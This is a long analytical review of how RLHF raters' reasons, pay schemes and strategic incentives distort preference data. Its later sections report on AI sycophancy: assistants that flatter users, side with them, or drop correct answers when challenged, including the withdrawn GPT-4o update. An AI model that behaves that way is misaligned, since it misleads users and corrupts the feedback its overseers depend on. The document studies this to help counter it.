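A rating that is a false report or an empty answer doesn't reflect the rater's approval. If her approval has shifted, the rating still reflects it, but her approval no longer reflects the poem's merit.

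False reports, shifted approval and empty answers call for different remedies. Asking raters to be honest may reduce false reports, but it does nothing about shifted approval, because those raters are already being honest. Ending a bonus should end the false reports it caused, but a taste acquired under pressure may remain after the pressure is gone. For empty answers, the simplest remedy is to let people decline to choose. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged their raters to record a tie when two outputs seemed about equally good, and dropped the ties before training the reward model.

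Some things influence a rater without being reasons she acts on. A rater who has just had good news may like every answer a little more than usual. She does not think, "I had good news, so this summary is good", and if someone pointed out the connection, she would probably try to correct for it. Hieronymi observes that when we ask someone why she admires a person, we usually want her reasons for admiring him, not an account of how the admiration came about. The good news is a cause of the rater's approval but not one of her reasons for it, so it is neither a right-kind nor a wrong-kind reason.

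Many things influence ratings without being reasons that raters would give. Ghafouri and colleagues note a finding from the psychology of decisions that people choose differently when they hear of a 90% survival rate than when they hear of a 10% mortality rate, although the information is the same. Few of these people would give the wording as their reason.

Causes such as a rater's mood contaminate ratings as much as wrong-kind reasons do. But a rater can report and reconsider her reasons if asked, which she can't do with a cause she never noticed. The effects of mood also tend to cancel out across many raters, unless their moods have a common cause, such as a long shift that tires the whole team.

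Money can affect a rating either as the rater's reason for it or only as a cause. A rater who clicks on A to get the bonus is acting on the bonus as a reason, but for a rater who is generous because good pay has made them cheerful, the pay is only a cause.

The table shows how each of the four motives might produce each kind of misleading rating, but not how common these cases are.

| Motive | False report | Shifted approval | Empty answer |
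|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | She picks the answer she thinks worse because it pays more | She looks for merits only in the answer that pays | On piece rates, she clicks without reading |
| Flattery | She returns a compliment out of politeness | The compliment makes her like the answer | She skips the answer and rewards the greeting |
| Social pressure | She hides her view from the team leader | She comes to share the team leader's taste | She has no view and copies the team leader |
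| Bonus for agreeing | She records the choice she expects from the majority | She learns to like what the majority likes | She has no view and guesses the majority's choice |

A bonus for agreeing is especially harmful when combined with empty answers, because it gives raters who might otherwise click at random a reason to guess the same way.

### Flattery as a hard case

Flattery is hard for the philosophers' accounts to handle because the compliment is part of the answer. Suppose that the tenant rates the summary herself, as a user of the chatbot, and that it opens by congratulating her on being careful about her lease. The summary contains this compliment just as it has a certain length, so if right-kind reasons are the object-given ones, the compliment is a right-kind reason to approve. But it does not make the summary any better, and the summary still omits the notice period.

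Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen considered a stricter test that would exclude reworded bribes by counting only an object's genuine properties, roughly those that can cause things to happen. The fact that approving of the summary would earn someone five dollars is not really a property of the summary in this sense. They rejected the test because it doesn't exclude the case of the demon who demands admiration for himself, since his disposition to punish people is a genuine property. The compliment would also pass the test, since it is there on the screen and makes the tenant smile.

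Eylon and Heyd (2008), in *Flattery*, describe flattery as excessive praise that aims to win someone's favour. They compare it to bribery with words instead of money, but note two differences. Unlike a bribe, which is typically an open deal, flattery succeeds only if its target takes it for an honest compliment. A compliment also loses its value as a compliment when used to flatter, whereas a gold coin keeps its value when used as a bribe. Even a true compliment from a flatterer conveys no knowledge, because he might just as well have given a false one if that had suited him.

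Eylon and Heyd say that flatterers who are unaware of their own reasons are similarly unreliable. Their point can therefore apply to a chatbot that opens most of its replies with praise, whether or not a chatbot can have motives. If the chatbot would have given a careless question the same compliment, the tenant learns nothing about her own question from it.

Flattery depends on going unrecognised, so the tenant is in a different position from the rater offered five dollars, who knows what the money is for. The tenant is unlikely to decide to approve because approving would be pleasant. More likely, she either gives the compliment no thought, in which case it is a cause of her approval but not a reason for it, or takes it as a sign that the chatbot understood her situation. In the latter case she takes it to bear on whether the answer is good, which for Hieronymi makes it a reason of the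 right kind, though a bad one. On Hieronymi's account, then, flattery would seldom be a wrong-kind reason.

Cosker-Rowland's test, which looks for consequences of having the attitude, does not help much either, because the tenant enjoys the compliment when she reads it, whether or not she then approves of the summary. Accounts that rely on a standard do better. McHugh and Way can say that praise for the reader does not make a lease summary any better. Schroeder can say that other people judging the same summary have no such reason to approve of it, since the compliment was not for them.

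A developer need not decide which label is correct, since the compliment makes the tenant's rating weaker evidence on any of them.

But a kind word is not always contamination. Eylon and Heyd recount that Plato, in the *Gorgias*, compared flattery to pastry cooking, which poses as a relative of medicine but aims at pleasure rather than health. He warned that people easily confuse the two because they are so close. Some reassurance might belong in a good answer if the tenant had written that she was frightened of signing, and honest praise could be the whole answer if she had asked for an opinion of her poem.

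Raters who respond to praise are not simply foolish. Eylon and Heyd think that honest compliments from competent people rightly please us, and that this is why trusting people are among the easiest to flatter. Warning raters about flattery may not protect them. In Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar*, a conspirator boasts that Caesar is most flattered when told that he hates flatterers. A chatbot could flatter a rater in the same way, by congratulating them on seeing through empty praise.

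### Three jobs a rater might have

A kind word can be part of what makes one answer good and irrelevant to the quality of another, so raters need to know what they are judging and on whose behalf. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that developers may give raters, often without saying which.

In the role Coyne calls extension, raters stand in for the system's designers in cases the designers have no time to judge. A rater should answer as she thinks the designers would, and if they disagree with her, they have no reason not to overrule her. In the evidence role, her judgement gives the designers a reason to believe something, which may be a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, or what a community thinks, such as whether its members would find a joke offensive. In the authority role, her choice, because of who she is, helps settle what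 the system should do, much as a legislator's vote does. Coyne thinks no single rater has this standing, but a group might if it were a random or representative sample of the public and the designers had agreed, at least tacitly, to follow its decisions.

Suppose the designers like short summaries, but a rater thinks this particular lease needs a long one. In the extension role, the designers' preference is a right-kind reason to pick the short one, because she is supposed to judge which summary they would choose, whatever she thinks herself. In the evidence role, it is a wrong-kind reason, like the team leader's fondness for rhyme. She is supposed to judge whether the summary would serve the tenant well, and a summary does not serve the tenant well just because the designers like it. If she acts on their preference in the evidence role, the designers receive their own opinion back and may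 mistake it for confirmation.

The designers may know a lot about summaries, so their agreement can be a sign of quality, like the word of a colleague who knows housing law. But a rating that only repeats the designers' opinion gives them no new evidence, and a rater who defers to them may be doing so more to keep her job than because of their expertise.

Whether a reason is of the right kind depends on the activity, as we would expect from Schroeder's account. So paying raters a bonus each time they agree with the designers is not always harmful. If the raters' job is to predict what the designers would choose, the bonus gives them an incentive to do it well. The same bonus would corrupt ratings that the designers meant to use as an independent check on themselves.

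Deferring to the designers would defeat the purpose of the authority role, since raters' votes count there only because they are independent. A rater's own taste also matters more than in the evidence role. If the developer asks which tone she would like a public chatbot to have, she can legitimately vote for the one she likes, but her liking is irrelevant to whether a drug dose is correct. Taking a bribe would presumably be as improper for a rater as for a legislator.

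Coyne argues that these roles call for different instructions. "Which best fits company policy?" invites a rater to extend the designers' judgement, while "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" asks her for evidence. Asking whether the system should be able to produce an output at all invites her to exercise authority. The roles also call for different checks. High agreement among raters is reassuring if they are meant to match a single standard, whether that standard comes from the designers or from the facts, but it means little if they are meant to represent a population that disagrees.

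Some combinations of roles are incoherent. Designers cannot select raters for agreeing with them, overrule those raters when they disagree, and then claim that the raters had independent authority. Extension and evidence also usually conflict, because they involve matching different standards. They are compatible when designers want raters to get the facts right, but then designers should choose raters for their knowledge, not their agreement. Evidence and authority fit together more easily. Coyne cites the philosopher David Estlund's comparison with juries, whose verdicts we may have reason to accept both because juries tend to find the truth and because their members are chosen at random.

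### The screening of InstructGPT's raters

Coyne's main example of extension is InstructGPT, the family of models that Ouyang and colleagues trained from GPT-3. The team says it was aligning the models to its own preferences as researchers, because it wrote the instructions and answered raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

It also chose raters partly for their agreement with the researchers. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model outputs, and the team compared their answers with its own. Candidates also wrote replies to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7, and said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech. The researchers made the final selection subjectively, using soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on flagging, 75% agreement on rankings and an average score of 6 for the replies. According to *RLHF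 Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, developers commonly screen raters by their agreement with experts and with one another.

A candidate can pass this kind of test by sharing the researchers' judgement or by being good at guessing it. The difference hardly matters if the raters' job is to extend the researchers' judgement, because both kinds of candidate will produce the ratings the researchers want. But it matters a great deal if the ratings are supposed to be evidence, because the screening would admit people who rate for a wrong-kind reason and might exclude someone who noticed a fault the researchers had missed.

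Researchers' own judgements also vary. In OpenAI's earlier paper *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers comparing summaries agreed with one another 73% of the time, and hired raters agreed with them 77% of the time. Agreement between researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 80% on the easiest, and reached about 95% where they had discussed the comparisons together. The task was narrower than InstructGPT's, so the figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that a 75% cutoff required candidates to agree with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

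The screening probably contributed little to InstructGPT's main results, since a second group of raters who took no screening test preferred the new models about as often. These unscreened raters agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened group.

Coyne also finds inconsistencies in the design. Asking candidates which groups they can judge sensitive speech about makes sense if raters are meant to supply evidence the researchers lack, but it conflicts with choosing raters for their agreement with the researchers. This criticism seems a little harsh, since researchers who want to respect what various groups find offensive could reasonably look for raters who know. But the researchers themselves decided which text counted as sensitive in the flagging test.

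A more serious problem is that the instructions told raters to make sure that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless without specifying whose standards to apply. Coyne doubts that a rater could tell from this whether to follow company policy, her own understanding of the words or the community's. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. These raters could choose different summaries, each judging merit as she understands it. Coyne suggests that vague instructions may partly explain why raters often disagree.

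For borderline cases, the guiding question was which output the rater would rather receive from a customer assistant trying to help her with the task. This is a sensible way to make raters think about the user, but a rater who enjoys compliments might honestly answer that she would rather receive the output that compliments her.

The team also had the raters put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness while they were producing training data. It reversed the order for the final evaluations, saying that truthfulness and harmlessness were what it really cared about. A pleasant answer containing a small falsehood could therefore deserve to win a comparison in training and lose the same comparison in the evaluation. Neither rating would have to be contaminated, since the rater could be judging exactly what the team asked her to judge in each case.

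### Preferences as proxies

If a developer wanted only to match people's preferences, it would be hard to say what is wrong with shifted approval. The flattered tenant does prefer the summary with the compliment, and a model that learns to write similar summaries gives her what she prefers.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences can serve as proxies for values but should not be the target of alignment. They think that RLHF already works this way in practice, although its developers describe it differently. Raters usually judge whether a response is good of its kind, for example by how well it follows the instructions, and seldom report what they want for themselves as end users. The developer wants the model to learn the standard behind these judgements, such as harmlessness, and the ratings are data about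 that standard.

On this view, wrong-kind reasons damage ratings as a bribe damages a witness's testimony. The tenant's approval was useful only as a sign of the summary's quality, and the compliment made it a worse one. Ratings can also mislead because the developer asked the wrong question. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Most say yes, which is good evidence of what they would enjoy but not of what the model ought to do, all things considered.

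One could still try to match preferences but count only informed ones. The tenant would presumably not prefer the summary if she knew that the notice period was missing and that the chatbot praises everyone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution because it handles preferences that change as people learn more. But preferences also drift and adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings, and the later preference may then be no better informed than the earlier one. A rater who has come to love rhyming verse after a year under her team leader may know everything there is to know about the poems. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that it is not obvious how to tell legitimate changes of this sort from illegitimate ones.

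They propose instead to align each AI system with standards that suit its role, which for a general-purpose chatbot means the ideal of a good assistant. They describe a good assistant as one that respects the user's values, avoids manipulating them and does not pretend to know which option is best when a choice is hard. They want everyone with a stake in the system to negotiate these standards. If they are right, collecting more ratings cannot settle what the ratings ought to measure. Ouyang and colleagues likewise say they are not claiming that the researchers, the raters or the company's customers are the right source of preferences.

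For factual questions, a developer may be able to do without approval. People say they want accurate answers, but *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that when they give feedback, they favour whatever feels right given what they already believe. It proposes measuring accuracy with forecasting scores and calibration tests, which compare a model's confidence with how often it is right. This works only where something other than people's opinions can settle the answer, as it can for a notice period but not for a poem about a goldfish.

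## Paid raters and bonuses for agreeing

Even when a developer has settled what raters should judge, how they are paid can give them reasons to click that have nothing to do with merit. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, says that feedback is "elicited through a mechanism, not passively observed". Economists use "mechanism" for the rules that determine what each person gains from each possible report. For a paid rater, the most important rules are those that set her pay.

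| Pay | How a rater earns more | What it tempts her to do |
|---|---|---|
| Flat wage | By working longer | Coast, since careful and careless work pay the same |
| Fee per comparison | By finishing more comparisons | Click quickly without reading |
| Bonus for matching known answers | By passing the checks | Guess what the checker thinks, and relax when no check seems likely |
| Bonus for matching other raters | By choosing what others choose | Report the view she expects the majority to hold |

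A flat wage or a fee per comparison favours neither answer, so these forms of pay mostly lead to uninformative ratings. Developers add bonuses to encourage raters to take care, but a bonus depends on which answer the rater picks, so it can also push the rater towards a particular answer.

### Raters who flip coins

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a simple model of carelessness. A rater gives an item her full attention with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. When she pays attention, she chooses answer A as often as the population of careful people would. If 80% of careful people prefer A and she attends to half of her items, she picks A 65% of the time. Random answers like these shrink A's lead without reversing it. Liu and colleagues attribute carelessness to tiredness and lack of expertise, without assuming bad intentions, and expect raters to save effort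 if nobody monitors them.

An expert can redo some of a rater's items to check whether she is careless, but this works badly when reasonable people disagree. Suppose that careful raters and the expert each have a 70% chance of choosing A. A fully careful rater then agrees with the expert 58% of the time, and one who is careful on only four items in five agrees 56.4% of the time. Detecting such a small difference takes many items. For three of the four datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, even an ideal test needed 100 to 500 checked items per rater. They point out that a company able to pay experts for this much checking could have them do the rating instead, but would then need a way to assess the experts.

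One proposal is to give raters some items twice. A rater who flips a coin matches her earlier answer half the time, while a careful rater nearly always matches hers, apart from an occasional honest change of mind. If such changes produce a mismatch on 1% of repeated items, a fully careful rater agrees with herself 99% of the time. A rater who is careful on the same four items in five both times, and flips a coin on the rest, agrees with herself 89.2% of the time. That difference is much easier to see, and the developer doesn't need an expert.

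Repeated items catch raters who choose at random, but not those who follow a lazy rule. Someone who always picks the longer answer, or the one that compliments her, agrees with herself perfectly and hardly has to read. A careful rater who is torn between two good poems may look worse. Real inconsistency also does not seem to be random. In two RLHF datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues found that it leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. If those raters had been choosing at random, removing them should mostly have strengthened the existing majorities.

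### Turning checks into pay

Liu and colleagues compare two ways of paying for consistency. A two-level contract pays a base salary, plus a fixed bonus if the rater gives consistent answers on enough of the repeated items. A linear contract pays in proportion to the share of repeated items she answers consistently. They compare each contract with an ideal case in which the company can directly observe how careful she is.

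With n checked items, the company's shortfall from that ideal shrinks like 1/n under a linear contract and like 1/√(n log n) under a two-level one. Going from 100 to 400 checked items cuts the linear contract's shortfall to about a quarter and the two-level contract's to a little under half. They also prove that no contract can shrink the shortfall faster than 1/n.

The difference comes from risk. Raters dislike uncertain pay, so a company has to pay them extra to accept it. Under a linear contract, pay follows an average that becomes steadier as the number of checks grows. Under a two-level contract, a rater who would clear the bar comfortably gains by reducing her effort until she is only just above it, so she always runs some risk of missing the bonus. If raters cared only about their average pay, a linear contract would reach the ideal with any number of checks.

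An earlier result by Frick and colleagues (2023) favours two-level contracts, but it applies to workers who choose among a few fixed levels of effort. Care in rating seems to be a matter of degree, as Liu and colleagues say. Liu and colleagues' ranking of the contracts rests on proofs and simulations and covers only how carefully raters work under each one. Neither contract would stop a rater from earning full pay by always picking the longer answer.

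### Golden questions

A developer can check raters by mixing in questions whose answers it already knows, which the industry calls golden questions. OpenAI applied a similar test when hiring raters for InstructGPT, with a 75% agreement cutoff. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) studied paying raters a base salary plus a bonus for passing a golden-question check, in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*.

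They argue that golden questions need nearly certain answers, because when two answers are equally likely to be right, a wrong one is no evidence of carelessness. The questions should also look like ordinary items, or raters will be careful only on those. They recommend using a few tens of questions, or up to a hundred, because raters can find ways to get around a small set.

To find golden questions automatically, the researchers ran comparisons through a reward model and kept those where its predicted probability for either choice was furthest from 50%. On most of the six datasets, the model's prediction matched the human label for over 90% of the tenth of items where it was most confident. They then tested 90 people on Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. Some were checked with golden questions, and others with questions containing an instruction such as "Please select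 the first option". For each type of check, the researchers compared the accuracy on ordinary items of people who got every check right with that of people who missed at least one. The difference was larger when the checks were golden questions.

The researchers take this to suggest that golden questions influence how people work. But comparing people who passed with people who failed mainly shows that the questions sort raters well, and does not show that a bonus made anyone more careful.

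Golden questions chosen for a reward model's high confidence reward raters for agreeing with that model. This is harmless when the losing answer is gibberish. But a reward model learns from earlier ratings, and if earlier raters liked compliments, it may confidently prefer some flattering answers. A rater who marked those answers down would then fail the check and lose her bonus. The 90% match with human labels doesn't rule this out, because the people who supplied the labels may have liked compliments too. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest that experts filter the candidate questions. The experts could keep only those where they can justify the preferred answer, such as a pair of lease summaries in which one gives the correct notice period and the other gives a wrong date.

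### A bonus for matching

Golden questions are of little use for rating a poem, so a developer may pay raters for agreeing with one another. Suppose raters call outputs good or bad, and 70% of raters see a typical output as good. One rater sees a particular output as bad. She takes her reaction as some evidence of how others will react, so she expects only 60% of them to call it good.

Suppose a rater thinks an output is bad, and she earns $1 if her verdict matches that of another rater picked at random. She can expect 60 cents if she says "good" and 40 cents if she says "bad". Honesty therefore costs her 20 cents on average, even if her judgement is sound. If everyone who dislikes the output reasons this way, the developer sees unanimous approval of an output that 30% of raters thought was bad.

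Raters as a group also earn more if they all say "good" to everything. If everyone is honest, in 18 of every 100 pairs the first rater calls the output bad and the second calls it good, and in another 18 the reverse happens. So raters match 64% of the time and earn an average of 64 cents. If they all say "good", they always match and earn a dollar each time.

In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) state that a plain matching bonus works only if each rater, whatever her reaction, expects the other rater to be more likely to share it than to have any other single reaction. The rater in the example expects only 40% of people to share her reaction, so the condition fails. It tends to fail for people with minority views, whose honest reports a developer may need most.

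Now suppose she earns $1 if her verdict matches another rater's on the same output, but loses $1 if it matches another rater's on a different output. Raters call other outputs "good" 70% of the time and "bad" 30% of the time. On average, she now earns $0.40 − $0.30 = $0.10 by answering honestly and $0.60 − $0.70 = −$0.10 by conforming.

Raters who like the output also earn more by being honest. Given the same figures, a rater who sees it as good expects about 74% of others to agree, so she earns about +0.04 on average by saying "good" and −0.04 by saying "bad". Saying "good" to everything earns nothing on average, because subtracting the matches on other outputs removes whatever a rater could earn just by knowing that most verdicts are favourable.

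### Peer prediction

Economists and computer scientists call payment rules of this kind peer prediction. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced it in 2005. In their scheme, the designer turns each report into a forecast of another rater's report and pays for the forecast's accuracy. In the example, "bad" would become a forecast of a 60% chance that the other rater says "good", and "good" would become a forecast of a 74% chance. A rater who sees the output as bad believes the 60% forecast, so she expects to earn more by saying "bad". But the designer must know both percentages in advance.

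In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh removed that requirement for questions with two possible answers by having each rater judge several items. The match-minus-match payment above follows their approach. It works when nothing distinguishes the items before raters judge them, so that a verdict on one is a fair baseline for another.

Comparisons between pairs of answers are not alike in this way, since a rater who prefers A to B and B to C will probably prefer A to C. In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) use this consistency to design a payment rule suited to RLHF data. Suppose a rater thinks summary A is better than summary B. This suggests that A is strong and B is weak, so a third summary, C, is more likely to beat B than to beat A. If she picks A, she earns a bonus when a second rater prefers C to B and pays a penalty when a third rater prefers C to A. If she picks B, she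 earns the bonus when the second rater prefers B to C and pays the penalty when the third prefers A to C.

Chen and colleagues prove that each rater does best by being honest if she expects the others to be honest, and that the raters would not earn more if they all adopted another strategy. They would earn the same if they all reversed every answer. On real data about people's tastes in sushi and music, honesty still paid better than misreporting, although the data did not perfectly fit the assumptions of the proof.

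Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, works even with a single question and does not require the designer to know any percentages. Each rater gives her own answer and also guesses how many others will give each answer. Part of her score is

log(actual share giving her answer ÷ predicted share giving her answer)

where the predicted share is an average (a geometric mean) of everyone's guesses. If 30% of raters say "bad" and the average guess was 25%, each person who said "bad" scores log(30/25), or about +0.18. If 70% say "good" and the average guess was 75%, each of them scores about −0.07. The score is high for answers that are more common than people expected. The other part of her score is a penalty that grows as her guesses depart from the actual shares, so that it pays to guess carefully.

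Honest raters can expect a larger bonus because people who hold a view usually think it more common than other people do. The rater who dislikes an output expects 40% of raters to dislike it too, while those who like it expect about 26% to dislike it, so she can expect "bad" to be more common than raters predicted on average. Prelec's proof assumes a large group of raters with the same background beliefs, and the extra question slows every rating. Differences in background beliefs are a problem for most peer prediction methods, but *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies peer prediction to language models, proves that a large and diverse enough pool of participants can make up for them.

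### When the bonus has a threshold

These proofs show that honesty gives the highest average score, so honesty also pays best on average if a rater's pay rises in proportion to her score. Many employers prefer to pay a bonus only to workers whose scores pass a cutoff, partly because it makes better use of a fixed budget. Zhang and colleagues show that a cutoff can make lying worthwhile.

Another scheme, the peer truth serum, pays raters more for matching on rare answers. In the example, a match on "good" scores 1/0.7, or about 1.43, and a match on "bad" scores 1/0.3, or about 3.33. Honest raters average about 1.14 per output, while a rater who always says "bad" averages 1.00. But if the company pays a bonus only for the top score of 3.33, an honest rater gets it 12% of the time, when she and her partner both see the output as bad, while a rater who always says "bad" gets it 30% of the time.

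Zhang and colleagues therefore propose a stricter standard called stochastically dominant truthfulness. An honest rater must be at least as likely to reach every score cutoff as a rater using any other strategy, provided the other raters are honest. No other strategy then does better than honesty under any bonus scheme in which a higher score never lowers the bonus. The researchers found that none of the existing schemes they examined meets this standard without strong assumptions about how raters' reactions are related.

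One fix is to pay raters by lottery, with each rater's score setting the chance of winning. In the match-minus-match example, scores run from −1 to +1, so an expected score of +0.10 becomes a 55% chance of winning and −0.10 becomes a 45% chance. Each rater either wins or does not, so only the chance matters. However, the lottery makes pay noisier, so it reflects effort less closely.

Their own scheme, enforced agreement, keeps more of that link for questions with two answers. The designer fixes how many "good" and "bad" verdicts count for each rater. If a rater says "good" too often, the scoring rule flips some of her "good" verdicts to "bad" at random before comparing her verdicts with her partner's, so she gains nothing by saying "good" more often to match the majority. In their two-answer tests, even a fixed half-and-half split usually beat the other schemes that met the standard.

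### Sincere reports of a shared reaction

Peer prediction is designed to get raters to report their real reactions, but it does nothing to ensure that those reactions are based on the output's merit.

The match-minus-match payment rewards whatever reaction raters have in common. Suppose that half the outputs in a batch open with a compliment, and that all the raters sincerely like those and dislike the rest. They always match on the same output and match half the time on different outputs, so each earns an average of 50 cents per output, compared with only 6 cents for the honest raters in the earlier example. If one rater ignores compliments and judges only the content, and the content is no better or worse in the complimentary outputs, she matches the others half the time on both the same output and different ones, so she earns nothing on average.

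Raters can earn a bonus for agreeing without rating sincerely. If they all expect each other to call long outputs good and short ones bad, each does well to do the same without reading. Proofs that such bonuses encourage honest ratings usually don't rule this out, because they assume that a rater has one reaction to each item and can only report it, misreport it or ignore it.

Similar schemes have succeeded where the underlying judgement was mostly right. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, treated many answers from one language model as a group of respondents and trained the model on their truth-serum scores, without using any correct answers. On true/false questions, the share of answers that the model changed under pressure from a user fell from 23% to 4%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. They note that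 the scheme draws out the model's own belief, which need not be correct. They also treat sycophancy as separable from the model's honest answer, much like a false report. But a taste for compliments that shapes what raters actually approve of can't be separated from their honest answers.

### Raters who want to steer the model

All these payment rules require paid raters, and *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that contracts, performance tests and golden questions are not feasible with ordinary anonymous users. Users may also want to change how the model behaves, a motive that a few cents would not outweigh. Someone who wants a chatbot to take her political side has a reason to rate its answers more harshly or more generously than she thinks they deserve. Such a rating is also a false report, but she gives it because she cares about what the developer does with it.

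*Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) points out that a rater scoring answers from 0 to 10 can drag the average towards her view by giving a 0 or a 10. When she can only choose between two answers, she can exaggerate by being too consistent. If she picks one style of answer 95 times in 100 instead of 73, the score gap that the Bradley–Terry formula infers grows from 1 to almost 3. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) identifies this exaggeration as the loophole that matters. If raters could change only which answers they favour, and not how strongly, RLHF would approach a voting rule under which they gain nothing by misreporting.

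Pooling ratings from people with different tastes gives raters another way to distort the outcome. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a result by Siththaranjan and colleagues that reward models trained on such pooled ratings in effect use the Borda count, in which an option earns points for each rival it beats. Voters can manipulate a Borda count by ranking their favourite's strongest rival last, even if they think it second best.

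Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call a training method strategyproof if no rater can get a model she likes better by misreporting her preferences. They show that two existing methods for combining diverse preferences are not strategyproof, and that with one of them a single strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, a rater who disagrees sharply with everyone else pretends to care a great deal about a feature of the answers that matters to nobody, including her.

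They then prove that any strategyproof method with k raters can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction, however much data it has. For 40 raters, that is 2.5%. The proof treats training as an election and uses a classic theorem that a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Following one voter works badly if everyone else wants the opposite, and two fixed options may both be useless. The 1/k figure is a worst case, and following one rater would do little harm if raters mostly want the same things.

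The trade-off is less severe under further assumptions. Kleine Buening and colleagues estimate how much each rater cares about each feature and take the median across raters, while allowing for uncertainty in the estimates. Exaggeration affects a median less than a mean. If three raters' weights on formality are 1, 2 and 6, the mean is 3 and the median is 2. If the third rater claims 60, the mean rises to 21 but the median stays at 2. The method is approximately strategyproof, provided the developer can adjust each feature of the model's behaviour independently of the others. The resulting model approaches the best one as raters and comparisons increase, but their guarantee requires the number of comparisons per rater to grow faster than the square of the number of raters.

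Hao and Duan reach the opposite conclusion about the median because they assume that raters, who give feedback repeatedly, want as much weight as possible in the final decision. Under a median rule, these raters all converge on a common answer that may be nobody's real view. Simple averaging fails too, because it never gives more weight to the more accurate raters.

Their alternative reduces a rater's weight each week according to the squared error of her feedback, measured against what customers turn out to prefer. They prove that honesty then gives a rater the most influence in the long run, and simulations with artificial raters support this. But this method measures accuracy by customers' reactions, so if customers enjoy compliments, the raters who best predict this will gain influence.

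## Flattery and agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or praise its user when that is not warranted. The usual explanation is that raters prefer answers that please them, so training produces more such answers. If so, ordinary pleasure contaminates ratings on a large scale, even without a bonus scheme. The evidence supports a weaker version of this explanation, in which raters somewhat favour answers that side with the user, though in many of these cases the user is right.

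### Early evidence from preference data

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants trained on human feedback by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants judged an argument or a poem more favourably when the user claimed to like it. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake 98% of the time when users questioned its correct answers.

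To find out whether raters had encouraged this, the team examined HH-RLHF, a public collection of crowdworkers' comparisons from Anthropic. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to what the user already believed. The researchers then predicted raters' choices from these features:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if A has more of the feature, −1 if B does and 0 if neither does, and each α is the weight that best fits the raters' choices. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the difference in scores written as a sum of weighted features. The fitted model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out data, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

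Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, though not always the best. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also raised that chance. The analysis relies on GPT-4 to judge which answer is more truthful. If GPT-4 missed some true statements that raters recognised, a preference for accurate answers would look like a preference for agreement when the user was well informed.

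In a second experiment, the researchers wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. Crowdworkers chose between an answer that corrected the user and a persuasive one that agreed. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. The workers did not hold the misconceptions and could not look anything up. Those who picked the false answer probably made a factual mistake because its argument was persuasive. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether people approve of answers for pleasing them.

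### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's fullest explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes an update that combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

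Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI believes that the changes in the GPT-4o update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. It has not published a comparison of the update with and without the new signal based on thumbs-up ratings, so it is unclear whether those ratings taught the model to flatter. The trial of the update is better evidence about approval, because users liked a model that OpenAI had to withdraw within days.

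An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and says that the company will give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This makes sense, since a user may give a thumbs-up to one compliment but tire of repeated flattery.

### Rating an answer that takes your side

Experiments can show more directly whether people give higher ratings to answers that side with them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined that they had written one of four posts on the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all four cases, but GPT-4o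 had sided with the poster. Each participant read a reply that sided with either the poster or the forum, and rated its quality from 1 to 7.

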